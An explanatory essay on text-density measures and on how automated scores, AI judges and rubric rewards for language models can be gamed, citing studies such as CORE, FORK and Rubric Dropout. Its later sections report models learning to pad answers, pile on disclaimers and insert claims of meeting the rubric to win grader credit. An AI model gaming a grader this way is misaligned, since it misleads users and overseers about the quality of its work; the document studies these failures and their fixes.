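Propositional idea density is the number of ideas, or propositions, divided by the number of words. Psychologists use it to study language and aging. *Idea Density and Grammatical Complexity as Neurocognitive Markers* finds five propositions in "The old man walked slowly down the dusty road": the man is old, he walked, the walking was slow, the road is dusty, and he walked down it. The sentence has nine words (the paper counts eight), so its density is 0.56. According to *Idea Density in Japanese for the early detection of dementia*, the program CPIDR automates the proposition count by tallying verbs,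 adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and coordinating conjunctions such as "and", then adjusting the total with 37 rules.

Definitions of this measure vary. *Open Brain AI and language assessment* counts only unique propositions and defines a proposition as a complete thought, typically with a subject, a verb and an object. By that definition, the sentence about the old man might contain one proposition instead of five.

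The other candidates are simpler:

- Lexical density is the share of words that carry content, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as opposed to function words such as "the", "of" and "which".
- Entities per word is the rate of named people, places and organizations, and of dates.
- Claims per sentence is the average number of statements that someone could check separately.
- Technical terms per word is the rate of words that a general reader would have to look up.

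Here is an invented passage to score:

> Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in London in 1928. The drug inhibits transpeptidase, which crosslinks peptidoglycan in bacterial walls. The wall then weakens, and the cell swells and finally bursts.

The table uses CPIDR's basic count, without the 37 rules, and treats "transpeptidase" and "peptidoglycan" as the technical terms.

| Measure | Fleming sentence | Transpeptidase sentence | Bursting sentence | Whole passage |
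|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional idea density | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Lexical density | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Entities per word | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Claims per sentence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Technical terms per word | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.07 |

Idea density and lexical density rank the sentences in opposite orders. Only the transpeptidase sentence has technical terms, only the Fleming sentence has named entities, and all the sentences make the same number of claims.

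Real texts can show the same disagreement. *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density* reports almost no correlation (0.05) between idea density and semantic density, another estimate of how much meaning a text contains, in language samples from 30 people.

The meaning of "information density" is no more consistent. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses it for how much of an explanation's wording matches a reference explanation, with a penalty for excessive length. *Scoring Without the Engine* (Bajemon and Rochet, 2026) uses it for a score that is 70% Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a text is.

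A high idea density score is also weak evidence of good writing. *Rapid adaptation of predictive models during language comprehension* cites earlier work in which idea density did not correlate with school grades in English. *Propositional density*, a review, notes that scores vary with genre, so a score that is normal for a story may be unusual for an explanation.

### Totals and rates

The penicillin passage makes 9 claims in 29 words, or about 31 per 100 words. Adding "Penicillin is a medicine, and many people have heard of it" raises the total to 11 claims but lowers the rate to about 28 per 100 words. An evaluator who wants to discourage this kind of padding should therefore usually prefer the rate.

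Rates can also be gamed. Adding "Penicillin exists" raises the total to 10 and the rate to 32, because it makes a claim in only two words. Joining the three original sentences with "and" triples the number of claims per sentence without adding content. Reducing an explanation to a list of names can raise the number of entities per word.

### Hard cases

Every word in the list "transpeptidase, peptidoglycan, autolysin" is a technical term, so its lexical density is 1, the maximum. But nobody could learn from the list that penicillin blocks one of these substances from working on another, because it doesn't state how they are related. Idea density can be used to detect this problem, since it depends on verbs, prepositions and other connecting words, and the list has none.

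"Fleming lived. Fleming breathed. Fleming worked." makes three true claims that no reader needs in six words, a rate of 50 per 100 words compared with 31 for the penicillin passage. The counts also don't measure truth. Changing London to Paris and 1928 to 1958 would make two of the passage's claims false but leave every number in the table the same.

A good explanation of one idea can score badly on concept density. An answer might spend a hundred words explaining that penicillin spares human cells because they have no wall, using few names or technical terms. Each sentence that clarified the idea without adding another would lower the number of distinct ideas per word. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in models that predict human preferences, constructs pairs of answers of about the same length, in which one briefly touches on many aspects of a topic and the other covers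 the most relevant aspect in depth. Counting the aspects mentioned would favor the broad answer even if it explained none of them.

Finally, a text can be correct and relevant but too dense for its reader. The transpeptidase sentence is efficient for a pharmacology student but probably useless to a patient. Each measure in the table gives it the same score for both readers, because the measures depend only on the text.

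### The case for density

Density is valuable when the added concepts are ones the reader wants. *From Sparse to Dense* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a method called Chain of Density. GPT-4 first summarized a news article in a way that named few entities. It then repeatedly found important missing entities and rewrote the summary to include them without making it longer. Compared with summaries from an ordinary prompt, these summaries used more original wording, combined more material from different parts of the article and relied less on its opening.

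In a study using 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, people preferred summaries that were denser than GPT-4's ordinary ones and almost as dense as those written by people.

The design avoids some of the problems above. Because the length was fixed, the model could not add entities by padding, and it was supposed to add only important ones. It also had an article to draw them from, whereas a model answering from memory can make up a name or a date.

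Readability limits how dense a summary should be, because each new entity leaves fewer words to explain how it relates to the rest. Adams and colleagues warn that a summary can become "overly dense and hard to follow". The preference for a density close to that of human summaries is evidence for a suitable range, not that denser is always better.

In conversation, density may not help at all. In *MT-PINGEVAL* (2026), Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues had pairs of language models play cooperative games in which each player had information the other lacked. In one game, one player described a photograph and the other had to pick it out of a set. Lexical density, which the researchers calculated by multiplying the share of content words by a measure of each turn's novelty, did not correlate with success.

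People playing a similar photograph game succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, more often than any model, although their speech had an average lexical density of 25, compared with 40 to 70 for the models. The comparison is rough because the people spoke aloud, had no word limit and chose from a larger set of photographs. Speech contains many words such as "okay" and "um", which lower density but may help two people coordinate.

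An evaluator can also look for unnecessary words directly. In *ConCISE*, Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten each answer in three ways, and based a conciseness score on how much it could remove. The best version had a rank correlation of 0.63 with human ratings. This was a fairly easy test, because GPT-4o had produced the wordy answers by adding filler and repetition to existing ones. Ghafari and colleagues also point out that a financial disclosure can look redundant but be essential.

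### Automated essay scoring

Schools and testing companies faced similar problems long before chatbots. Automated essay scoring dates back to the 1960s, and its appeal is speed. Engadget (2014) reported that such programs could grade 16,000 essays in 20 seconds. Perelman (2020) explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that these programs use numerical proxies for the qualities of good writing.

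Les Perelman, a retired MIT professor, built a program to show that students could get high scores from several scoring programs by adding the right proxies for quality to any essay, however incoherent. The Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, writes grammatical nonsense such as "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." According to Engadget, its essays could score 90% or better on automated tests.

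One of these programs was e-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS). According to a commentary published by NEPC, an education policy center, e-rater favored long and uncommon words. The main objection to Perelman's work is that BABEL essays are "bad faith writing" and real students don't write that way. The commentary's response is that a program that can't understand an essay isn't assessing it in good faith either. The objection is weaker still for language models, which can learn to game a score without any bad faith.

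ETS responded by adding a detector. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor report that e-rater could flag BABEL essays without adversely affecting a large set of genuine ones. They describe BABEL as just one gaming strategy and urge developers to make their systems measure more of what good writing involves. A detector for nonsense would not stop a student from writing coherent sentences full of impressive but irrelevant words. Independent testing has also been difficult. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman says ETS would no longer give him access to e-rater unless he let it review his publications and remove references to its product.

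### Scores based on true claims

Checking claims is an obvious improvement on counting them. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a widely used way to do this. A language model splits an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. An evaluator then checks each fact against a knowledge source, such as Wikipedia, and calculates the share that the source supports:

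$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{supported atomic facts}}{\text{all atomic facts in the answer}}$$

If one of the nine claims in the penicillin passage were false, the passage would score 8/9, or 89%. A model's FActScore is its average over the questions it answers. The paper acknowledges that the metric measures precision and not recall, so a model can score higher by writing fewer facts or by declining to answer. *OpenFActScore* (2025), which presents an open-source version, notes that the metric also assumes every atomic fact is equally important.

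Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) exploited that assumption in *CORE*. They point out that a biography of Joe Biden can get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. To see whether a model could learn such tricks, they trained two small models, Mistral 7B and the much older GPT-2, to write biographies full of either trivial or repetitive facts. They scored the biographies with FActScore alone and with their own filter, also called CORE, added.

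| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Even GPT-2 easily outscored Mistral's ordinary biographies when it stated trivial facts. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model must know at least one fact about a person to benefit from repeating it.

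CORE selects which claims to check. It never selects two claims if one follows from the other. For example, "Michael Collins was a pilot" follows from the claim that he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11, so only one of them can count. Among the permitted combinations, it chooses the one with the greatest total informativeness. The informativeness of claim $c$ is

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

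where $H$ is a set of statements true of almost anyone in a biography, such as "this person exists". If a claim has a 95% probability given those statements, its weight is about 0.05. A claim with a 1% probability has a weight of 4.6. CORE drops claims that the statements already imply.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies with false ones, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough added sentences, the altered biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but they never did when CORE was used.

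CORE slightly lowered the score for ordinary biographies. On medical questions, where the researchers used a different fact-checking method, it lowered the score for ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. This may be a fair correction for trivial claims in those answers, but the filter could also have removed some useful basic facts. Unlikely claims can also be irrelevant. Forty obscure facts about Fleming's childhood could pass the filter in an answer about how penicillin works, unless the evaluator uses CORE's optional relevance check. Jiang and colleagues say the filter cannot guarantee protection against every form of gaming.

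#### Empty phrases

Some factuality scores rise even when a text gains no facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, examined programs that check whether a summary agrees with its source. They looked for word pairs common in high-scoring summaries and chose the phrase "the document discusses" to test. They also tested a sentence stating that the summary's information came from the document.

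Adding either phrase to a summary raised its scores from several programs by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error. Replacing the whole summary with one of the phrases raised scores by more than 0.2. In an example the researchers describe as cherry-picked, adding "The document discusses" to a dubious claim about water having "structural memory" raised the score given by a program called MiniCheck from 0.005 to 0.49.

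GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model, was hardly affected when the researchers prompted it to do the same job, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source document. When the document contained false information, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases. It made the equivalent mistake in 0.2% of cases when the document was accurate.

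### Informative answers that are wrong

An AI judge can also favor informative answers without counting anything. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one example, the question is what a park is called, and the photograph doesn't show the name. One answer correctly says so. The other gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench, and the judge prefers that answer. When asked the question directly, the same model correctly answers that the name can't be determined from the image.

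Zou and colleagues define informativeness as how richly an answer goes beyond a minimal reply. They had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, and then compared AI judges' choices with people's. GPT-4o as a judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they had chosen the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they had chosen the less informative one. The difference of 59.0 points is its informativeness bias. The bias was still 44.6 points among pairs of nearly equal length, so length explains only part of it.

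The image made little difference to how often GPT-4o agreed with people, which was 66.5% of all comparisons with the image and 65.5% without it. People chose the more informative answer in about 68% of the pairs, so a judge that always chose that answer would have agreed with them slightly more often than GPT-4o did. An evaluator who looked only at the overall agreement rate could easily miss the problem.

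The bias score may overstate how often judges put informativeness ahead of truth. It assumes that people who chose the less informative answer did so because it was more correct, but some may have preferred a shorter or clearer one. The judges tested are also old by now.

The researchers' remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the image and merge them into one reference answer before choosing. This raised GPT-4o's overall agreement with people to 75.8%. When people preferred the less informative answer, agreement rose to 45.3%, a large improvement but still below the 50% expected from random guessing. The judge can fail to remove a false detail while writing the reference, or prefer the wrong answer even when the reference is accurate. In a test with another model, BIRCH nearly doubled the time per comparison.

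### A score designed to resist manipulation

Bajemon and Rochet took a different approach, which was to limit how much anyone can gain by adding concepts. Their score rates web pages from 0 to 100 for use by AI search systems. It has eleven components, including entity density, information density and the density of statistics, and uses no language model. Each component $f_i$ also runs from 0 to 100, and the main part of the score is

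$$\sum_i w_i \cdot 100\sqrt{f_i/100}$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Because of the square root, raising a component from 4 to 16 only doubles its contribution, from 20 to 40 before weighting. Further additions bring less and less, but the first few are the most profitable.

Bajemon and Rochet tested this by adding quotations, statistics or references to sources to 500 pages. A single dose of quotations produced the largest average gain, 6.1 points, but at eight times that dose the gain fell to 3.5 points. Stuffing pages with keywords lowered the score.

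These limits apply to the kinds of manipulation the designers anticipated. The score could not distinguish pages with inserted spam links, scattered keywords or boilerplate text from pages with the same amount of neutral filler. It also depends only on the page's text, so a false statistic can raise the score as much as a true one.

A score that resists manipulation can still be useless, as it would be if it gave every page 50. Bajemon and Rochet's score only weakly predicts which of five pages an AI search system will cite most for a given question, with a rank correlation of 0.11. They attribute much of this weakness to the fact that the score doesn't take the question into account. A program that compared each page with the question reached 0.39 without any special training for the task.

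## Training on checklists of required points

An evaluator who wants to credit only useful ideas can mark answers against a rubric, and developers increasingly use rubrics to train models too. Rubrics suit questions that have no single answer for a program to check, such as requests for medical advice. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports suggesting that the makers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all used rubric-like criteria in training or in preparing data.

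### From checklist to reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question without seeing the rubric.
2. A grader, which is an AI judge, decides for each criterion whether an answer meets it, yes or no.
3. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total weight.
4. A training algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers like those with above-average rewards, and less likely to write answers like those below average.

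If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The usual algorithm for the last step is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers meet 10, 12, 12 and 14 of 20 equally weighted criteria. Their rewards are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, which become −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then makes the fourth answer more likely and the first less likely. If all four had the same reward, the model would learn nothing from that question.

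Yang and colleagues reproduce a rubric for a question about the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence could answer it, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Several concern the age range. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two medical names for the condition, each used at least twice. Only two criteria favor a brief or focused answer, and a long answer can probably meet one of them by stating the age range briefly at the start.

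When all criteria have equal weight, the reward is the answer's coverage of the required points. This is better than counting concepts of any kind, because irrelevant ideas don't raise the reward. But the reward is still a count of required points, so anything in the answer that no criterion mentions has no effect on it.

The model must also guess what is on the list and, as with right-or-wrong grading, it loses no points for a wrong guess. It may have to guess a lot. In medical tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, an untrained model earned about 0.75 of the possible reward when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not.

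### Errors by the grader

Mahmoud and colleagues studied two ways this training can go wrong. The grader may credit a point that the answer does not make, an error that a better grader could prevent. Or the grader may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important.

Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions, with rubrics from the public collection RubricHub. GPT-4o mini was the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. Three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) were reference judges and had no influence on the training. On medical answers, the weak grader agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%.

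Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly credited and measured the share, by weight, that all three reference judges rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

The share of new credit given in error can rise even if the model is not exploiting more errors, because a constant number of errors makes up more of the new credit when real improvement slows. But the medical answers also got worse. The reference judges' reward peaked at step 250 and then slipped. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, it ended at 0.316. Larger versions of the model, with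 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in wrongly credited points.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the grader's mistake:

- In 36.0%, the answer met only part of the criterion, for example by giving two items where the criterion required three.
- In 34.6%, the grader inferred something that the answer never stated.
- In 29.4%, the grader accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

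All of these mistakes favor answers that mention a subject without being specific. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

A model can also earn credit by including praise for its answer in the answer itself. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model whose answers increasingly included claims of having met the rubric, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged claims of correctness or compliance in 3,082 of 4,096 answers. In 41.2% of the groups, all eight answers had full marks, so the rubric could no longer separate good answers from bad ones. The researchers regraded the flagged answers with a stricter prompt that required the grader to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met.

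Developers who cannot afford reference judges may still be able to detect when training stops helping. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Within each run, changes in the gap correlated with the reference judges' reward at 0.91 to 0.97. But the reference judges also used the rubric, so the method probably cannot detect faults the rubric omits.

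### Gaps in the rubric

To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained on medical questions by the strong grader. When the reference judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges saw no rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without a rubric, on scales from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

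| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. But overall quality fell less with the strong grader than with the weak one. In ratings that covered all four training runs, it fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one.

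The researchers attribute this to rubrics mostly listing things to include. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics, and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and 8.6% to avoiding errors or other faults. The table shows how often answers met each kind of criterion before and after training.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met by original | Met by trained model |
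|---|---|---|---|
| Make a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| List certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Use a suitable style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Respect a restriction | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contain no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The largest gain was for disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. Specific statements carry far more weight but improved much less, presumably because the model has to know the facts to make them. The imbalance in the rubrics is understandable, since listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or bloated.

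Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and the numbers of claims and false claims also rose. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training. Comparing different questions would have been misleading, because answers to hard questions cover fewer points and contain more errors. The table gives the correlations with how fully an answer met each broad group of criteria.

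| | Things to include | Things to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| Number of claims | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Number of false claims | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are false | −0.01 | −0.12 |

As answers included more of the listed points, they grew longer and contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The five-point model used earlier is based on a similar assumption, that one in five further claims is false however many there are.

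### Limits and replications

These correlations do not establish the mechanism, because length, the number of claims and coverage all grew during training, and quantities that grow together correlate whether or not one causes another. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest retraining with a different balance of criteria. They trained each configuration only once, and tested for gaps in the rubric only with the 7-billion-parameter model.

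The reference judges, which are also AI models, agreed reasonably well with human experts about whether answers met individual criteria, but the researchers did not check the judges' overall preferences against people's. The judges may also have valued brevity too highly. They had instructions to give separate ratings for conciseness and relevance, and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. They scored factual correctness by the number of errors, so a longer answer with the same error rate would score lower. The fall of 0.85 points therefore does not mean that the model's statements had become less reliable on average.

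A replication in medicine partly answers this objection. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and had an AI judge score it on separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage of the ordinary HealthBench rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on the doctors' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

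The paper attributes the decline to adding up the scores for each criterion, which lets a model make up for missing the crucial decision by offering easy advice that nobody requested. The researchers tested this by editing answers before any training. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

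Length alone does not seem to explain the decline. Training with a tighter limit made answers 42% shorter than ordinary training did, but they still scored only 27.1 on the doctors' criteria. Ordinary training had made answers about four times as long as the original model's, so even the shortened ones were more than twice the original length. The test therefore does not show what would happen at that length.

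Rubric training does not always have these effects. In the same study, a comparable quality score fell in science and dialogue but rose by 16.0 points in writing, for reasons the researchers could not identify. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), rubric training shortened final answers from 683 tokens to 364. The paper cautions that shorter answers can still contain other shortcuts.

### A reward for precision

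*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a reward called FORK, which combines coverage with a previously missing measure of precision. FORK measures precision sentence by sentence.

A language model first divides the answer into sentences, discarding greetings and headings. The grader then identifies which sentences contribute to each criterion. Every criterion has one credit to share equally among those sentences, so sentence $i$ receives

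$$c_i = \sum_j \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j}$$

where $m_{ji}$ is 1 if the sentence contributes to criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $K_j$ is the number of sentences that contribute to that criterion. Criteria to which no sentence contributes are left out of the sum. A sentence is necessary if its credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for the answer. If four sentences repeat one point, each gets 0.25, and with a threshold of 0.5 none of them counts. Stating the point once earns the full credit.

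The grader checks separately whether each sentence is correct. With $N_i$ equal to 1 for a necessary sentence and $C_i$ equal to 1 for a correct one, the precision of an answer with $n$ sentences is

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i$$

The reward combines precision with coverage, $R$, as

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The setting $\beta$ determines the balance between them. At $\beta = 1$ they matter equally, and higher values give more importance to coverage.

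#### An example with ten points

Suppose a question has ten equally important points, and a model writes two answers. Answer A covers six points in eight sentences, seven of which are correct and needed. Answer B covers eight points in 40 sentences, 12 of which are correct and needed.

| | Coverage | Precision | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6/10 = 0.60 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Answer B | 8/10 = 0.80 | 12/40 = 0.30 | 0.44 |

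A reward for coverage favors B, and $F_1$ favors A. B overtakes A once $\beta$ is above about 2.3. The ranking also depends on the points having equal value. If one of the two points that only B covers is a warning to call an ambulance, a patient may be better off with B.

The precision reward does not encourage the model to cover only six points, as A does. If B dropped 25 of its 28 unneeded or incorrect sentences, its precision would rise to 12/15 and its $F_1$ to 0.80, higher than A's. Under a coverage reward, these cuts would not change B's reward.

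#### Results

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the medical questions from RubricHub, using different rewards. GPT-5.4 evaluated the results. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. It made this comparison without a rubric, using the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues' judges.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length (characters) |
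|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage, with more weight on things to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
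| FORK ($\beta = 1$) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK's win rate was 68.0%, compared with 10.6% for the best coverage reward and 3.1% for the standard reward. Its answers were 2.6 times shorter than those from the standard reward, and their coverage was about three points lower. In science, where Ryu and colleagues used $\beta = 1.25$, FORK's win rate was 61.5%, compared with 38.6% for the standard reward.

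To balance the rubric, one coverage reward added general criteria requiring that everything in the answer be necessary and correct, and another put more weight on existing criteria about things to avoid. Neither helped much, possibly because a yes-or-no criterion about the whole answer has no effect once every answer in a group fails it. If all 16 answers to a question contain padding, they all lose the same credit, so the criterion gives GRPO no signal to favor the least padded one. FORK's precision changes with each unnecessary sentence, so it can still distinguish between answers with different amounts of padding.

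Ryu and colleagues give examples of extreme padding. Asked whether allergies cause coughing, the coverage-trained model answered, signed off with "Stay well!", and then answered the question again several times. On a calculus problem, it reached the correct result and then added a "verification" step that contradicted that result. The FORK model did not repeat its answer to the first question or add a contradictory step to the second.

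FORK improved on the original model by less than its win rate might suggest. The overall rating rose from 4.94 to 5.20 on the seven-point scale, with gains in completeness and safety. Factual correctness was about the same (4.81 compared with 4.90), and FORK's answers were still less concise than the original model's. The simpler reward based on the grader's overall preference had nearly as high a win rate as FORK, but its coverage was five points lower.

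The win rates also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. One variant of FORK used precision criteria written for each question before training, and its answers averaged 6,748 characters. It won 20.7% of comparisons under the first set of instructions and 88.6% under another, while FORK itself won 68.0% and 84.8%, respectively. This strengthens the suspicion that the first instructions favored short answers. Ryu and colleagues left the models trained on coverage rewards out of the second comparison because they had won so rarely in the first, so it is unclear how badly they would have done under the second set of instructions.

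The precision measure counts a useful sentence as unnecessary if the rubric omits its point. Splitting the credit can also penalize a point that needs four sentences of explanation. The training grader's judgments of necessity correlated only 0.53 with the majority view of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. A model that learns to exploit the necessity judgments could raise its measured precision without writing better answers.

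### Dropping or grouping criteria

Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, randomly removes a fraction of a question's criteria at each training step, keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all answers in a group against the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, earns credit only at the steps that keep that criterion.

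Dropping half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score for the 8-billion-parameter model over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. A smaller model had the largest gain in medicine, 3.0 points. Dropping about 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because those remaining no longer represented the whole rubric.

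Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with ordinary training and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, at 31.2% and 31.5% in medicine. A developer with access to the stronger judge would therefore have done at least as well by stopping ordinary training at its peak. All but one of the settings had a single training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

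Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because if three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together, which raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

In the ten-point example, dropout would not give answer A a higher reward than answer B. If B covers all of A's points and two more, no selection of criteria can put A ahead. With five of the ten points dropped at random, B wins 78% of the time and ties otherwise. Dropout makes it harder to exploit particular criteria, but it does not penalize unneeded sentences. The stronger judge in these experiments also marked answers against rubrics, so its scores do not show whether a judge without a rubric would prefer the results.

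*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a different fix, which groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Easy advice then can't make up for a missing decision in the same group. Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. The score on the doctors' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1, and coverage rose from 32.1 to 35.0. Answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The rewards for separate groups still add up, so a model can gain by covering more of them.

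### Charging for length

Evaluators can instead correct the score after training. HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench based on clinicians' conversations, does this with a formula that the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) also applies to HealthBench Hard:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the rubric score from 0 to 1 and $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters. Every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 lowers the score by 2.9 points out of 100 on HealthBench Professional and by 7.8 on HealthBench Hard. The penalties differ because the two tests use different values of $c$.

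The choice of $c$ can determine whether training appears to have worked. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' HealthBench evaluations, the trained model gained 9.6 points while its answers grew by 1,377 characters. The Professional rate would subtract 4.0 points for the extra length, leaving more than half of the gain, while the Hard rate would subtract 10.8 points, turning the gain into a small loss. Both rates penalize a necessary sentence as much as padding of the same length.
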